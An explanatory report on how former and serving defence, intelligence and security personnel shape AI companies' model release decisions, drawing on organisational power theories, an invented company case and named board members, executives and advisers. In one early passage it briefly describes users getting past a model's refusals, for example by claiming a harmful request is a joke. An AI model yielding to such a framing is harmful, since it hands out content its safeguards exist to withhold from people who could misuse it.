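# Influence of security and defence personnel over AI deployment and release decisions

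## What is a release decision, and who counts as security and defence personnel?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) decide whether, when and to whom to release each new model, and with which safeguards. People with a career in defence, intelligence or security now take part in some of these decisions, either from inside the company or from a government post. Most public information about their role comes from the United States and dates from 2024 or later. In January 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dropped a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies (Lazzaro, 2024, *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military*). Other developers have since taken on military customers and government testers. It is much easier to show that security personnel are involved than that they change what a company does.

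### What a company releases

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as text or code. Most current models are neural networks, which learn from data by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. The weights are the numbers that record those strengths once training ends. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, which is why companies guard the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, uses "frontier AI" for systems that match or exceed the most capable of the day. A frontier model from two years ago is therefore probably not one now.

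Safeguards are the measures a company puts around a model to prevent harmful use. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) separates these from refusals, the mechanisms that reject a harmful request, such as one for a program to break into a hospital's network. Users can get around refusals. In an example from the *Playbook*, a user gets a forbidden answer by telling the model that the request is a joke. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of the advantages and disadvantages of holding models back, lists other safeguards that companies can add when they run a model on their own computers, including identity checks, limits on how fast a customer may send requests, and monitoring.

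### The steps of access

Release is a matter of degree. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, accessible through a programming interface, downloadable and fully open. Companies and governments have since added detail at the closed end, where most of the security argument now takes place, and five steps describe current practice better.

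A model's first users are the company's own staff. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls this internal deployment. It examined more than 20 legal texts and found that the word "deploy" could cover internal use in most of them. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, treats internal use as a separate decision. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), large developers must describe how they assess catastrophic risk when they decide to deploy a model or to "use it extensively internally". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that a public release brings scrutiny, to which companies often respond with improvements, while internal use gives outsiders no signal. There would therefore be little public evidence if an official or a security chief affected a decision about internal use.

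Government-only use may come next. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), provides for up to 30 days of it on a voluntary basis. The model may then go to trusted partners, which are organisations the company picks to use it before the public does, or instead of the public. These groups differ greatly in size. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model, which finds flaws in software, to a small group of large US technology firms, according to Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber checks applicants' identities and has grown to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026). Some of them can use a variant of the model that is more permissive about hacking tasks, so OpenAI has in effect made two release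 decisions about closely related models. The same paper warns that when the group is small and closed, the benefit to defenders depends on whom the vendor privately chooses to include. Whoever chooses the partners has some power, even without a say over the launch date.

General access means anyone can sign up through a website or a programming interface. The model still runs on computers the company controls, so the company can close an account, make the model refuse more requests or withdraw it. A company that releases the weights for download loses this control, because nobody can recall the copies and a capable user can retrain them not to refuse.

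This difference in reversibility is the main argument for staged release. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a small, selected group on a hosted service, where the developer can update or shut down every instance, and widening access as testing continues. A company can skip steps, and many models never reach the last one. The steps also do not need set dates. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* proposes ending a head start for defenders only after concrete milestones, such as tested patches for the flaws the model has found. A person can therefore change a release without stopping it, by adding a step, lengthening one, or changing the condition for moving to the next.

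### Who the people are

Former officials are people who once worked in the military, an intelligence service or a defence ministry and now work for a company, advise it or sit on its board. They may bring contacts, knowledge of threats and a habit of secrecy, but they no longer hold state power.

Serving security and defence officials influence AI companies from outside. In October 2026 President Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the administration's AI czar. Clayton also leads a new body, the Super Intelligence Force, that coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies. The Hindustan Times article *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that Emil Michael, an under secretary in the defence department, is another of its leaders. The other two leaders come from the trade commission and the federal personnel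 office, so the Force is only partly a security body.

Company security staff protect model weights from theft and test models for dangerous abilities. Many have never served a state. Dane Stuckey, whom OpenAI hired as chief information security officer in October 2024, had spent a decade at Palantir, a data company with large military contracts. The case is borderline, but working for a contractor is not state service, so on these facts Stuckey belongs with the security staff. Lazzaro mentioned the appointment alongside OpenAI's growing interest in defence work but conceded that it might be just a new hire. Some people belong to two groups, such as a retired intelligence officer who runs a company's security team. This overlap matters because such a person's influence in a meeting may come entirely from their current job.

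Four US government bodies come up repeatedly:

- The Department of Defense runs the armed forces. A 2025 executive order lets it use the name Department of War. The House of Representatives voted 216 to 212 in July 2026 for a bill containing the change, according to Freking (2026), in *House votes to adopt Department of War renaming in annual defense bill*, but in late October Congress had still not made it law, as Defence24 noted in *Trouble at the US Department of War. Are Trump's plans falling apart?* (2026).
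- The National Security Agency (NSA), part of that department, collects foreign signals intelligence and protects military communications, in the account of its own page *Mission & Combat Support*.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA, leads the cyber defence of federal agencies and coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests models for dangerous abilities under voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

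CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute and has been renamed twice. The first renaming, in June 2025, left its main work much the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. The second followed a 2026 directive in which Trump told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). NIST's website now lists the body as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the older name is still more familiar.

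CAISI's staff are hard to classify because they are civilians in a department concerned with trade, yet they test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and work with the defence department and the intelligence agencies. It seems reasonable to count them as serving security officials when they do that testing, but not when they write voluntary standards. Their position may be changing, as in October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to its science director and the National Cyber Director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information.

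### Forms of influence

Formal authority is the right to make the decision. In a company, the chief executive or the board normally has it, and a security chief has it only if the company's rules grant it. Officials may have formal authority over a related question. For example, under Executive Order 14409 the director of the NSA determines which models count as "covered", but cannot forbid a release on that basis.

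A veto is the right to stop a release but not to order one. In practice, it gives its holder more influence than that right alone suggests, because colleagues who need the holder's consent will offer changes in advance to get it.

Advisers have neither kind of right. Their influence depends on whether decision-makers trust them and have anyone else to ask.

Someone who controls information can shape the decision without recommending anything. The person who chooses the hacking test, sets the passing score or decides who sees the result also determines what options the others think they have. Secrecy increases this influence, because a chief executive without a security clearance has to accept or reject a classified finding without being able to check it.

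Security and defence personnel can influence a release decision from outside the meeting by controlling money or access. A defence customer can threaten to cancel a contract, and an agency can withhold clearances or test data that the company wants. Advice from a large customer usually also carries financial pressure.

### A test for influence

A person influenced a release decision if they held a position from which they could affect it, they tried to affect it, and the outcome would have been different if they hadn't tried. The outcome includes the release date, the list of partners and the safeguards, as well as the choice of whether to release.

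Evidence of position is usually public, in staff announcements and statutes. Evidence of attempts is found in memos, minutes and testimony, which usually become public only through leaks and lawsuits. The last condition is the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe what the company would have released without the attempt. The best substitutes are a plan that predates the attempt, or a similar model that the same company released when nobody intervened.

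The test is strict and will miss some real effects. A company that guesses what Pentagon officials would like and does it unasked is responding to their power, even though nobody tried to influence it. And if two people each press for a delay that either could have secured alone, neither made the difference individually, although together they did. It is better to describe such cases as they are than to broaden the definition to include them.

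The last condition holds only if four other explanations can be ruled out. One is legal liability. Lawyers may hold a model back because they expect lawsuits, or because a statute such as SB 53 requires an assessment that is not finished. Another is scarce computing power. A company without enough chips to serve the public will open its model to a few customers first, which looks the same as caution to outsiders.

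Competition usually hurries a launch, but it can also favour a restricted one. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models release as a game in which the company moves first and attackers and defenders then respond. A defender has to build and test a patch, while an attacker needs only a working exploit, so the same AI model speeds up the attacker more. Giving defenders early access offsets that advantage. Using parameters estimated with the help of language models, the study found that early access was the company's own best choice in 80 to 95% of simulated draws. These figures come from a mathematical model, not from observing actual companies, but they show that a company could have its own reasons to release to defenders first, even without a general on its board.

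The remaining alternative explanation is that the leadership already agreed with its advisers. Chief executives choose their advisers, and one who worries about misuse will tend to hire people who share that worry. The advice then matches the outcome without having caused it.

### An invented example

In an invented case, a company called Larch plans to open a new model to the public on 3 March. On 10 February the model scores 70% on a hacking test. The head of security, who spent twenty years in military intelligence, urges the chief executive to wait. On 20 February Larch announces that forty trusted partners will get the model on 3 March and the public six weeks later.

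Larch's chief executive could read the 70% score as a reason to wait, or as a sign that attackers will soon find an equally capable model elsewhere and waiting would achieve little. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, measured two real models from different developers at 71.4% and 68.6% on expert-level hacking tasks. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites both results in arguing that restricting a particular model gains some time, but less than people in the policy debate assume.

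Several other facts would only suggest influence: the security chief's career, the ten days between test and announcement, a press release that mentions national security, and a calendar entry for a call with the NSA. They would all be the same if Larch had made its decision because it was short of chips and used the security chief's warning as a respectable excuse.

Proof would require different documents. Suppose a launch plan dated 9 February shows that Larch had reserved the computing power for 3 March and that its lawyers had signed off. A memo from the security chief recommends the delay, and minutes record that the chief executive first argued for keeping the date, then gave way and cited the memo. No competitor changed its plans that fortnight, and no new legal problem arose. This evidence would show position, attempt and difference, and leave little for the rival explanations to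 account for.

This conclusion would be wrong if another document showed that the chief executive had told the board on 5 February that she would hold back any model scoring above 60%. The delay would then have happened even without the memo, and the question would be who persuaded her to adopt the 60% threshold. If the security chief drafted that rule a year earlier, they did influence the delay, but they did so when Larch wrote the rule.

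Even the strong version of the case shows only that Larch's head of security changed the release, not that military service had anything to do with it. A predecessor with no military service might have read the same score and written the same memo.

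## How do specialists gain power over decisions that are not formally theirs?

If any head of security might have written the memo that delayed Larch's launch, the influence came more from the job than from the person. Since the early 1960s, sociologists have studied why some departments get their way on decisions that formally belong to others, mostly in factories and universities.

*The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964), by the sociologist Michel Crozier, describes an early case in the French state tobacco monopoly. Machine breakdowns were the one serious uncertainty its factories faced, and only the maintenance engineers knew how to repair the machines. This gave the engineers power well beyond their position, as O'Byrne recounts in a thesis on power between departments. Preventive maintenance would have taken much of that power away.

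### Handling what others cannot predict

Hickson, in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* (1989), recalls meeting Crozier's idea in a textbook footnote and proposing to colleagues at the University of Alberta that they develop and test it. The result was strategic contingencies theory, which Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971), in *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, set out. A contingency, in their sense, is something one department needs for its work that depends on what another department does. Departments gain power by controlling contingencies, and their control depends on a combination of three conditions:

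- **Coping with uncertainty.** A department can prevent trouble, forecast it, or absorb it when it comes. Merely facing uncertainty brings no power. Other departments must be able to carry on as if the problem were under control.
- **Substitutability.** This is how easily the organisation could get the same work done by someone else. The easier that is, the less power the department has, so turning a task into a routine weakens whoever used to do it by skill.
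- **Centrality.** This has two parts. Pervasiveness is how many other departments a unit's work connects with, and immediacy is how quickly the main work would stop without it. O'Byrne's example is a finance office, which deals with everyone through the budget but could close for a while without halting production. A purchasing office deals with fewer people, but the factory stops when the stock runs out.

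On this theory, a security team in an AI company should have the most say over a release when misuse is hard to forecast, nobody else can interpret a hacking test, and the launch has to wait for the team's work. It would count against the theory if a team that met all three conditions kept losing disputes with product managers, or if a team doing routine checks any contractor could do kept winning them.

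Hinings and colleagues published the main test in 1974. They studied 28 departments in seven firms, first small breweries and then packaging factories, which they chose because each had the same simple set of departments. Coping with uncertainty was most closely connected with power, followed by immediacy, being hard to replace, and pervasiveness. If the same order holds in AI companies, a security chief who is copied into every discussion but cannot delay anything has little power.

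### Who got the money at Illinois

Gerald Salancik and Jeffrey Pfeffer studied this question by following 29 departments at the University of Illinois over 13 years, and published two papers in 1974. They asked every department head to rate the power of every department on an eight-point scale, and counted each department's seats on university committees. Power helped to explain how much of the general budget a department received, but so did its teaching load. Bell (1985) reproduces these results in *Some Theoretical Implications of Power, Resource Allocation, and Theories of Action*.

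They then looked at where the power came from. A department's rated power had a correlation of 0.72 with its share of outside grant and contract money, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Its correlation with the amount of undergraduate teaching was only 0.14, even though the same department heads ranked undergraduates above grants in importance to the university.

Salancik and Pfeffer also expected power to matter most when a resource was both scarce and badly needed. Graduate fellowships were the scarcest and most critical of the four resources they compared, and a department's share of them correlated at 0.90 with its seats on the university research board. For summer faculty fellowships, which mattered less to departments, the correlation was 0.31. The 0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Bell points out, the research board itself made some of the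 allocations. Department heads' ratings, used instead of board seats, give some support but much less, with a correlation for graduate fellowships of 0.58 that fell to 0.25 after allowing for objective criteria.

According to Bell, Frederick Hills and Thomas Mahoney found a similar effect of scarcity at the University of Minnesota. They compared 30 budget units between 1964 and 1975. Units with an advisory board of outsiders tended to get larger discretionary increases, and this association was about three times as strong in lean years as in good ones (standardised coefficients of 0.41 and 0.14). Seats on the university's senate committees, which allocated no money, brought no such gain. For a security team, the nearest equivalent to an advisory board would be supporters in government, who should help it most when the company is short of a resource such as computing power.

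### Larch after a break-in

Suppose intruders later enter Larch's network and copy part of an unreleased model's weights. Here is how three of Larch's units might compare on Hickson's conditions in the month before the theft and the month after.

| Unit | Coping with uncertainty | Hard to replace | Central to the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security, before | Low: patches and passwords | Low: contractors offer the same service | Low: most launches go ahead without it |
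| Security, after | High: finds out what the intruders took and shuts them out | High: only two of its staff may read the government's intelligence on the intruders | High: no launch until it declares the network clean |
| Product, before | High: forecasts demand and rivals' plans | Medium | High: sales suffer within days if it stops |
| Product, after | Medium: cannot promise customers a date | Medium | Medium: much of its work waits for security |
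| Safety research, before | High: predicts how the model will behave | High: few people can do the tests | Medium: launches need its results |
| Safety research, after | High, though executives are asking about intruders instead | High | Medium: its tests wait for clean computers |

Larch has not changed its rules on who approves a release, but the product unit now has to negotiate release dates with security staff. The safety researchers have lost influence, although their work is no worse than before.

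The security unit gains power only if it copes with the uncertainty. If it missed the intruders for three months and an outside firm found them, the outside firm handled the uncertainty, and the chief executive may well give it the job. The gain should also be temporary. Once the clean-up has become a checklist that contractors can follow, the unit is easy to replace again and its say over launches should shrink. If the chief executive still consults security about every launch two years later, the three conditions cannot be the reason.

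Astley and Zajac (1990), in *Beyond Dyadic Exchange*, found that a unit's power came from its place in the whole organisation's flow of work, not from the balance of favours between two units. At Larch, it is therefore not enough to ask which of security and product needs the other more. We also have to trace the entire path from training to launch and find the points where everyone has to wait.

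### Backers outside the company

Minnesota's advisory boards suggest that a unit can draw power from outside. The general version of this idea is resource dependence, the subject of Pfeffer and Salancik's *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, 2013) summarizes the theory: a firm's environment consists of other organizations with their own interests, and those that control resources vital to the firm can constrain it. According to AcaWiki's entry on the 1978 book, a firm is more dependent when the resource is more important, when fewer others control it, and when the holder is freer to decide who gets it.

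For an AI company, the resource might be a contract, a security clearance or intelligence about hackers. Staff who can obtain it should gain influence as the company needs it more, and lose influence once the company finds another source. The theory would be hard to defend if security staff had as much influence at a company that wanted nothing from the government as at one that depended on defence contracts.

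Firms can also try to manage their dependence, for example by giving a board seat to someone who might otherwise oppose them. Philip Selznick called this co-optation in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity in the American South. The Authority needed local support, so it handed much of its farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges and their allies. It got the support, but the newcomers also changed its policy, drawing it into their disputes with other federal farm agencies and weakening its plans for public land around the reservoirs.

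Selznick distinguished formal co-optation, in which newcomers share the responsibility but not the power, from informal co-optation, in which they share the power, often without a public title. A retired general on an AI company's board could be an example of either. Talking About Organizations' *Resource Dependence Perspective* notes that Pfeffer and Salancik thought even chief executives were largely symbolic, there to satisfy outside demands and take the blame when the firm could not meet them. A head of security could also serve that purpose.

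If a company appoints security figures to co-opt its critics, one would expect it to do so when officials threaten it, and the officials to become friendlier afterwards. A series of appointments without any such threat would suggest another motive. A change in release policy towards what the appointees wanted would be evidence that they have power, which is a separate question from why they were appointed.

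### Secrets

Max Weber argued in *Economy and Society* (1922) that every bureaucracy also tries to strengthen its position over the people it serves by keeping its knowledge and intentions secret. He compared a politician facing trained officials to an amateur facing experts. Some secrets are necessary, for instance in diplomacy and war, but Weber objected that officials extend secrecy well beyond that need because it protects them from criticism.

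Weber made an exception for business owners, who know their own trade better than any official does because their mistakes cost them money. This exception fits AI companies fairly well, but not completely. Larch's chief executive probably knows more about the company's model than anyone at the NSA, but less about who is trying to steal it.

If Weber was right, security staff should win disputes more often when colleagues cannot inspect their evidence, and should be reluctant to share it even when sharing would do no harm. But the opposite could happen, because a chief executive may discount a warning that comes without evidence, particularly after one or two false alarms. If executives overruled warnings based on secret evidence as often as those based on open evidence, secrecy would add nothing to the specialists' power.

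### Whose problem is it?

Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) covers cases where people disagree about what the problem is, whereas the discussion so far has assumed they agree. Occupations compete for jurisdiction, the recognised right to diagnose and treat a kind of problem. They press their claims in law, public opinion and the workplace, and a group with a strong body of abstract knowledge can take over a rival's problem by redescribing it. In one of Abbott's examples, Americans once took personal unhappiness to the clergy and later took it to psychiatrists.

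When a model scores 70% on a hacking test, a security specialist may see a weapon that a hostile state could steal and propose restricting access. A safety researcher may see a tendency that more training could reduce, and a lawyer may see a future lawsuit and propose rewriting the terms of service. If security staff gain jurisdiction, the company's choice of remedies should change, with access lists replacing retraining. If memos mention adversaries more often but safety researchers still choose the tests and remedies, security staff have changed only the company's vocabulary.

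In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argue that an issue in national politics becomes a security issue when someone presents it as a threat to the survival of something valuable, claims that it calls for emergency measures, and persuades the relevant audience. They call this process securitisation. It moves the issue from ordinary debate to a smaller group that can act quickly and often in private. The audience is easier to persuade when the speaker has authority or the threat resembles a familiar one, such as a foreign army. Theories of civilian control of the military address who should then have the final say.

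Within a company, the audience for an attempt at securitisation is the chief executive and the board. If they accept that a launch threatens national security, we would expect fewer people to take part in the decision and the company to skip some of its usual steps. If the same committee meets on the same timetable and weighs the same considerations, the attempt has failed, however often people say "national security". This applies whether or not the threat is real, so a decision can move to different people even when the company is right to treat a model as an emergency.

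### Copying the neighbours

A company may also create a powerful-looking security office because its rivals have one. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, 1983) gives three reasons why organisations in the same field grow alike even when this does not make them more efficient. Sometimes a government or a large customer pushes them all in the same direction. Sometimes they copy a successful organisation because they are unsure what works. Professionals with similar training also carry the same habits from one employer to the next.

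An AI company that imitates others would be expected to adopt security sign-offs and staged releases soon after a respected competitor does, in much the same form, whatever its own models can do. If companies instead adopt these measures after their own incidents and test results, imitation explains little. Five companies with the same security procedure may not be five independent cases, because four may have copied the first, and at some of those four the procedure may have no effect on releases.

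### Do the theories explain power or just rename it?

Salancik and Pfeffer's *Who Gets Power--and How They Hold onto It* describes power as hard to define but easy to recognise by its consequences, because people who have it get the outcomes they want. That invites a circular argument. One could infer that a security team is powerful because it got the delay it wanted, then explain the delay by the team's power. The Illinois study partly avoided this by asking department heads to rate departments' power separately from the budget figures. But the heads presumably had some idea which departments were rich, and may have rated them accordingly.

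*Information As a Strategic Contingency* (Crawford, 1997) shows how easily explanations of power can still become circular. Crawford surveyed 416 college libraries and tried to explain changes in their power during the 1980s. The strongest statistical pattern accounted for 76% of the variance, but it mostly linked growth in a library's professional and other staff, which Crawford counted as a source of power, to growth in its total staff, which Crawford counted as power. The next, at 58%, linked library directors' opinions of their libraries' centrality to the same directors' opinions of their libraries' power. The pattern for the library's share of the college budget, which is much harder to confuse with its supposed causes, accounted for 4%.

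It is also unclear whether Hickson's conditions produce power or result from it. O'Byrne describes a 1989 study in which Ran Lachman measured the conditions and departmental power twice, two years apart. The conditions correlated with power both times, but changes in them did not predict a department's later power once Lachman controlled for its initial power. Past power was the best predictor. Lachman suspected that coping, centrality and being hard to replace were signs of power rather than its sources. O'Byrne compares treating them as sources to discovering that rich people have wealth and concluding that wealth made them rich. Larch's security team might therefore keep its new say long after the intruders had gone.

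Other critics think the theory leaves out too much. Cathy Enz found in 1986 that departments whose values resembled top management's had more power. This makes it hard to show that security staff persuaded a chief executive, who may already have agreed with them. Clegg, in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power*, argued that an older complaint about "contingency" models, that they neglect how power works in organisations, also applied to Hickson's version. Whoever decided what the departments would be and which problems would count as critical had power before any department coped with those problems.

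The settings are also very different from AI companies. A university divides its budget among dozens of departments every year, which gives researchers figures they can analyse statistically. An AI company makes a few major releases a year, each unlike the last, and outsiders see little of how it decides. The closest evidence is probably *Intraorganizational power in high technology organizations*, which found that people in high-technology firms saw research and development as the most powerful department. Charles Perrow's 1970 study of traditional industries had ranked sales first. If AI companies are similar, security staff have to overcome the researchers as well as the sales staff.

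Defenders of the theories can point to repeated results. Pfeffer and William Moore studied 20 departments on each of two University of California campuses and found that power mattered more on the campus with less money, as Bell reports. *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power* (Saunders, 1990) found partial support for a modified version of the theory among 54 administrators at five universities. Hickson claims only that the 1971 paper put existing ideas into a form people could recognise and use, which seems fair. The three conditions are a good list of what to look for in an AI company, even if they don't establish what caused what. To avoid circular reasoning, an observer would have to record who could read the hacking tests, and who could replace those people, before the argument about a release began.

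Salancik and Pfeffer also argue that struggles for power help an organisation to face reality, and that the danger comes later, when authority and regulations protect the winners from change. On that view, Larch should want its security team to gain influence after a break-in, but should worry if the team then writes that influence into the rules.

Written rules may reduce this kind of politics. Ellen Chaffee repeated the budget research on 38 departments at Stanford, where the provost's office judged requests against explicit criteria, and found that power affected budgets less than it had at Illinois. But Bell noticed that the provost and staff had needed considerable power to get those criteria accepted.

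## Who has moved from military and intelligence service into AI companies, and does it change decisions?

Former soldiers and intelligence officials now work at every level of American AI companies, and their level determines how they can influence a release. Board directors can vote to remove the chief executive, executives can give orders, and advisers can weigh in only when asked. Junior staff may never meet the people who approve a launch, but they often write the documents those people read.

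### Directors and trustees

Paul Nakasone has the most powerful of these posts. He is a retired four-star general who led the NSA and US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations on computer networks, until February 2024, according to ABC News' *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board*. That June, OpenAI added him to its board and the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can require fixes or delays before a model ships. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* still listed him on both in June 2026. The foundation is the nonprofit that controls the company, and OpenAI's *Our structure* shows that almost all of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

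Nakasone is therefore in a position to affect a release. It is unknown whether he has tried to, because OpenAI does not publish the committee's minutes.

In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the committee. Christiano still had a government role, working with CAISI, when the OpenAI Foundation announced the appointment. Christiano has no vote on the company's board and is known for work in computer science, not defence. But CAISI tests OpenAI's models, so Christiano could be involved in the same test for both organisations unless Christiano stays out of it at one of them.

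Anthropic has no retired general in a comparable seat. Its nearest equivalent is Richard Fontaine, a member of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic appointed him in June 2025, citing the growing effect of advanced AI on national security. He was still a trustee in October 2026, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and once advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy. He is a security specialist, but calling him a former defence official would be a stretch.

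The new trustee, Christopher Stubbs, belongs to JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology. The other two trustees in October were the head of a health charity and a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, lists national security as one of four fields in which trustees should have expertise. If Fontaine left, the trust would probably look for someone with a similar background.

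The trustees choose directors but do not approve models. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists the committee's members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Neither is known for a career in defence or intelligence. At board level, OpenAI has put a security figure much closer to its release decisions than Anthropic has.

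### Executives

Joseph Larson, a vice president at OpenAI, runs its dealings with government. At the Pentagon, he oversaw Project Maven, which uses AI to analyse drone footage, and he later worked for Anduril, a weapons company. ExecutiveBiz's *Larson Joins Arkenstone Defense Board* describes him as a colonel and intelligence officer in the Marine Corps Reserve, so he serves part-time in the military while working at OpenAI.

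The other large developers have hired more from the White House than from the armed forces. In January 2026, Meta made Dina Powell McCormick, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, its president and vice chair, a much more senior post than Larson's. In 2025, Microsoft hired Lisa Monaco, President Obama's former homeland security adviser, to run its global affairs. That September, Trump demanded that Microsoft dismiss her and pointed to the company's government contracts, so hiring a well-connected former official can also worsen a company's relations with a government.

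The closest case at Google is Josh Marcuse, who ran the staff of the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of technologists that advises the Pentagon, and moved to Google's cloud business in 2020. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the panel for most of Marcuse's time there. xAI's main link comes through SpaceX, which bought it in February 2026. Terrence O'Shaughnessy, a retired general who had commanded US forces in North America, had already worked for SpaceX for several years.

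None of these people has a job title that includes approving models, although a company president can presumably get involved in anything.

### Advisers

On 2 November 2026 OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, who had been Secretary of the Army until September, as senior counselor for national security modernization. Vipers writes in the *Wall Street Journal* report *OpenAI hires former army secretary Dan Driscoll to cybersecurity role* that he will "oversee" this work, but OpenAI says he will advise senior leaders in a newly created job, with a particular focus on US allies. If the company's description is right, he has no formal authority over releases.

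Driscoll could still affect a release decision, because part of his job is to explain to OpenAI's teams what national security institutions need. A team deciding which allied governments should get a new model early might learn what those governments want mostly from him. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role*, adds that the appointment builds on Daybreak, a cyber defence programme that OpenAI has opened to Ukraine and offered to American utilities. Choosing who joins such a programme is also a small release decision.

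In August 2025 Anthropic announced a larger body, the eleven-member National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council. Anthropic (2025) lists a former deputy director of the CIA, a former acting secretary of defense, two former heads of the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons, a former cybersecurity director of the NSA and two former senators, one of whom had overseen $800 billion of defence and intelligence spending. Fontaine is also a member. No military service appears in the eleven biographies, so the council represents the civilian side of the security establishment.

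The council's stated tasks are to find uses for AI in areas such as cybersecurity and intelligence analysis, deepen partnerships with government, and support industry standards. Anthropic did not give it a role in deciding when to release models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* described the council as a way for the company to secure its place in a lucrative market. If that was the aim, it worked badly, since Anthropic was in open dispute with the Pentagon within about six months. Outsiders cannot tell whether the dispute would have been worse without the council.

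OpenAI and Anthropic have both drawn on former NSA cybersecurity directors. Rob Joyce was one of the outside experts OpenAI consulted when it formed its safety committee in 2024, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Appoints Former Head Of US Cyber Command To Its Board*. Dave Luber, who succeeded Joyce at the NSA, is on Anthropic's council.

### Staff

OpenAI began recruiting security staff in earnest in February 2024, when it hired Katrina Mulligan, who had worked on special operations policy at the Pentagon. She became head of national security partnerships, a job that includes structuring agreements with the Defense Department, according to *How OpenAI Hacked The Military-Industrial Complex*. That August, Sasha Baker, who had worked at the Defense Department and the National Security Council, took charge of national security policy. Claw Times, summarising an investigation by the magazine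 *Jacobin*, reports that OpenAI hired more than a dozen people with national security backgrounds that year, though some came from congressional offices and a programme to subsidise chip factories.

Staff like these can matter inside the company even without a vote. The Information reports that when employees objected to OpenAI's Pentagon contract in early 2026, Mulligan, chief executive Sam Altman and safety researcher Boaz Barak explained it to them. This is evidence that Mulligan tried to influence colleagues, but the company had already signed the contract, and the discussion was about what a customer could do with existing models, not whether to release a new one.

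Job advertisements show other routes of influence. OpenAI's advertisement for a *National Security Cyber Evaluation Lead* places the job in the National Security Policy team, within the department that deals with governments, and describes it as a response to recent government actions. An evaluator in that team may be more aware of officials' worries than one in a research group. The duties in Anthropic's advertisement for a *Head of National Security Sales (DoW/IC)* include meeting revenue targets from defence and intelligence customers and using their feedback to inform the product roadmap. Pentagon requests could therefore reach product teams through a salesperson, even if no former general is involved.

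### How large is the movement?

The best current count comes from the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that opposes such moves. Its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) identified 98 senior Biden administration staff who had joined AI companies, their investors, consultants or lobbying groups by 3 August. Nine days later, its *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) put the total above 100, with 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic, 9 at Meta and 3 at Palantir.

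These numbers can't be used as a count of defence personnel because they cover every department, from the Treasury to the State Department. All nine people at Meta came from the State Department or the White House. The numbers also leave out career soldiers, people who left government before 2021 and everyone who served only under Trump. Nakasone is hard to classify because he headed the NSA under Biden but was a serving officer whom Trump had first chosen for the job.

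The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has better figures for the older defence industry. It reported in 2008 that 52 contractors employed 2,435 former senior and acquisition officials in 2006 who had left the Defense Department since 2001. About 65% worked for seven companies. At least 422 of the officials could have been working on contracts connected with their former agencies. In 2021, the GAO reported that 14 of the largest contractors employed about 1,700 such officials in 2019.

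That is roughly 120 per contractor, several times the Revolving Door Project's total for OpenAI, even though the OpenAI figure also covers civilian departments. One might expect AI companies to have fewer, because they are new to this kind of hiring and depend much less on the Pentagon than a fighter jet manufacturer does.

### Executives in uniform

Some people have moved in the opposite direction, into the military, without leaving their companies. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its Reserve and put them in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, who was advising another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. They were to advise the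 Army on technology for about 120 hours a year.

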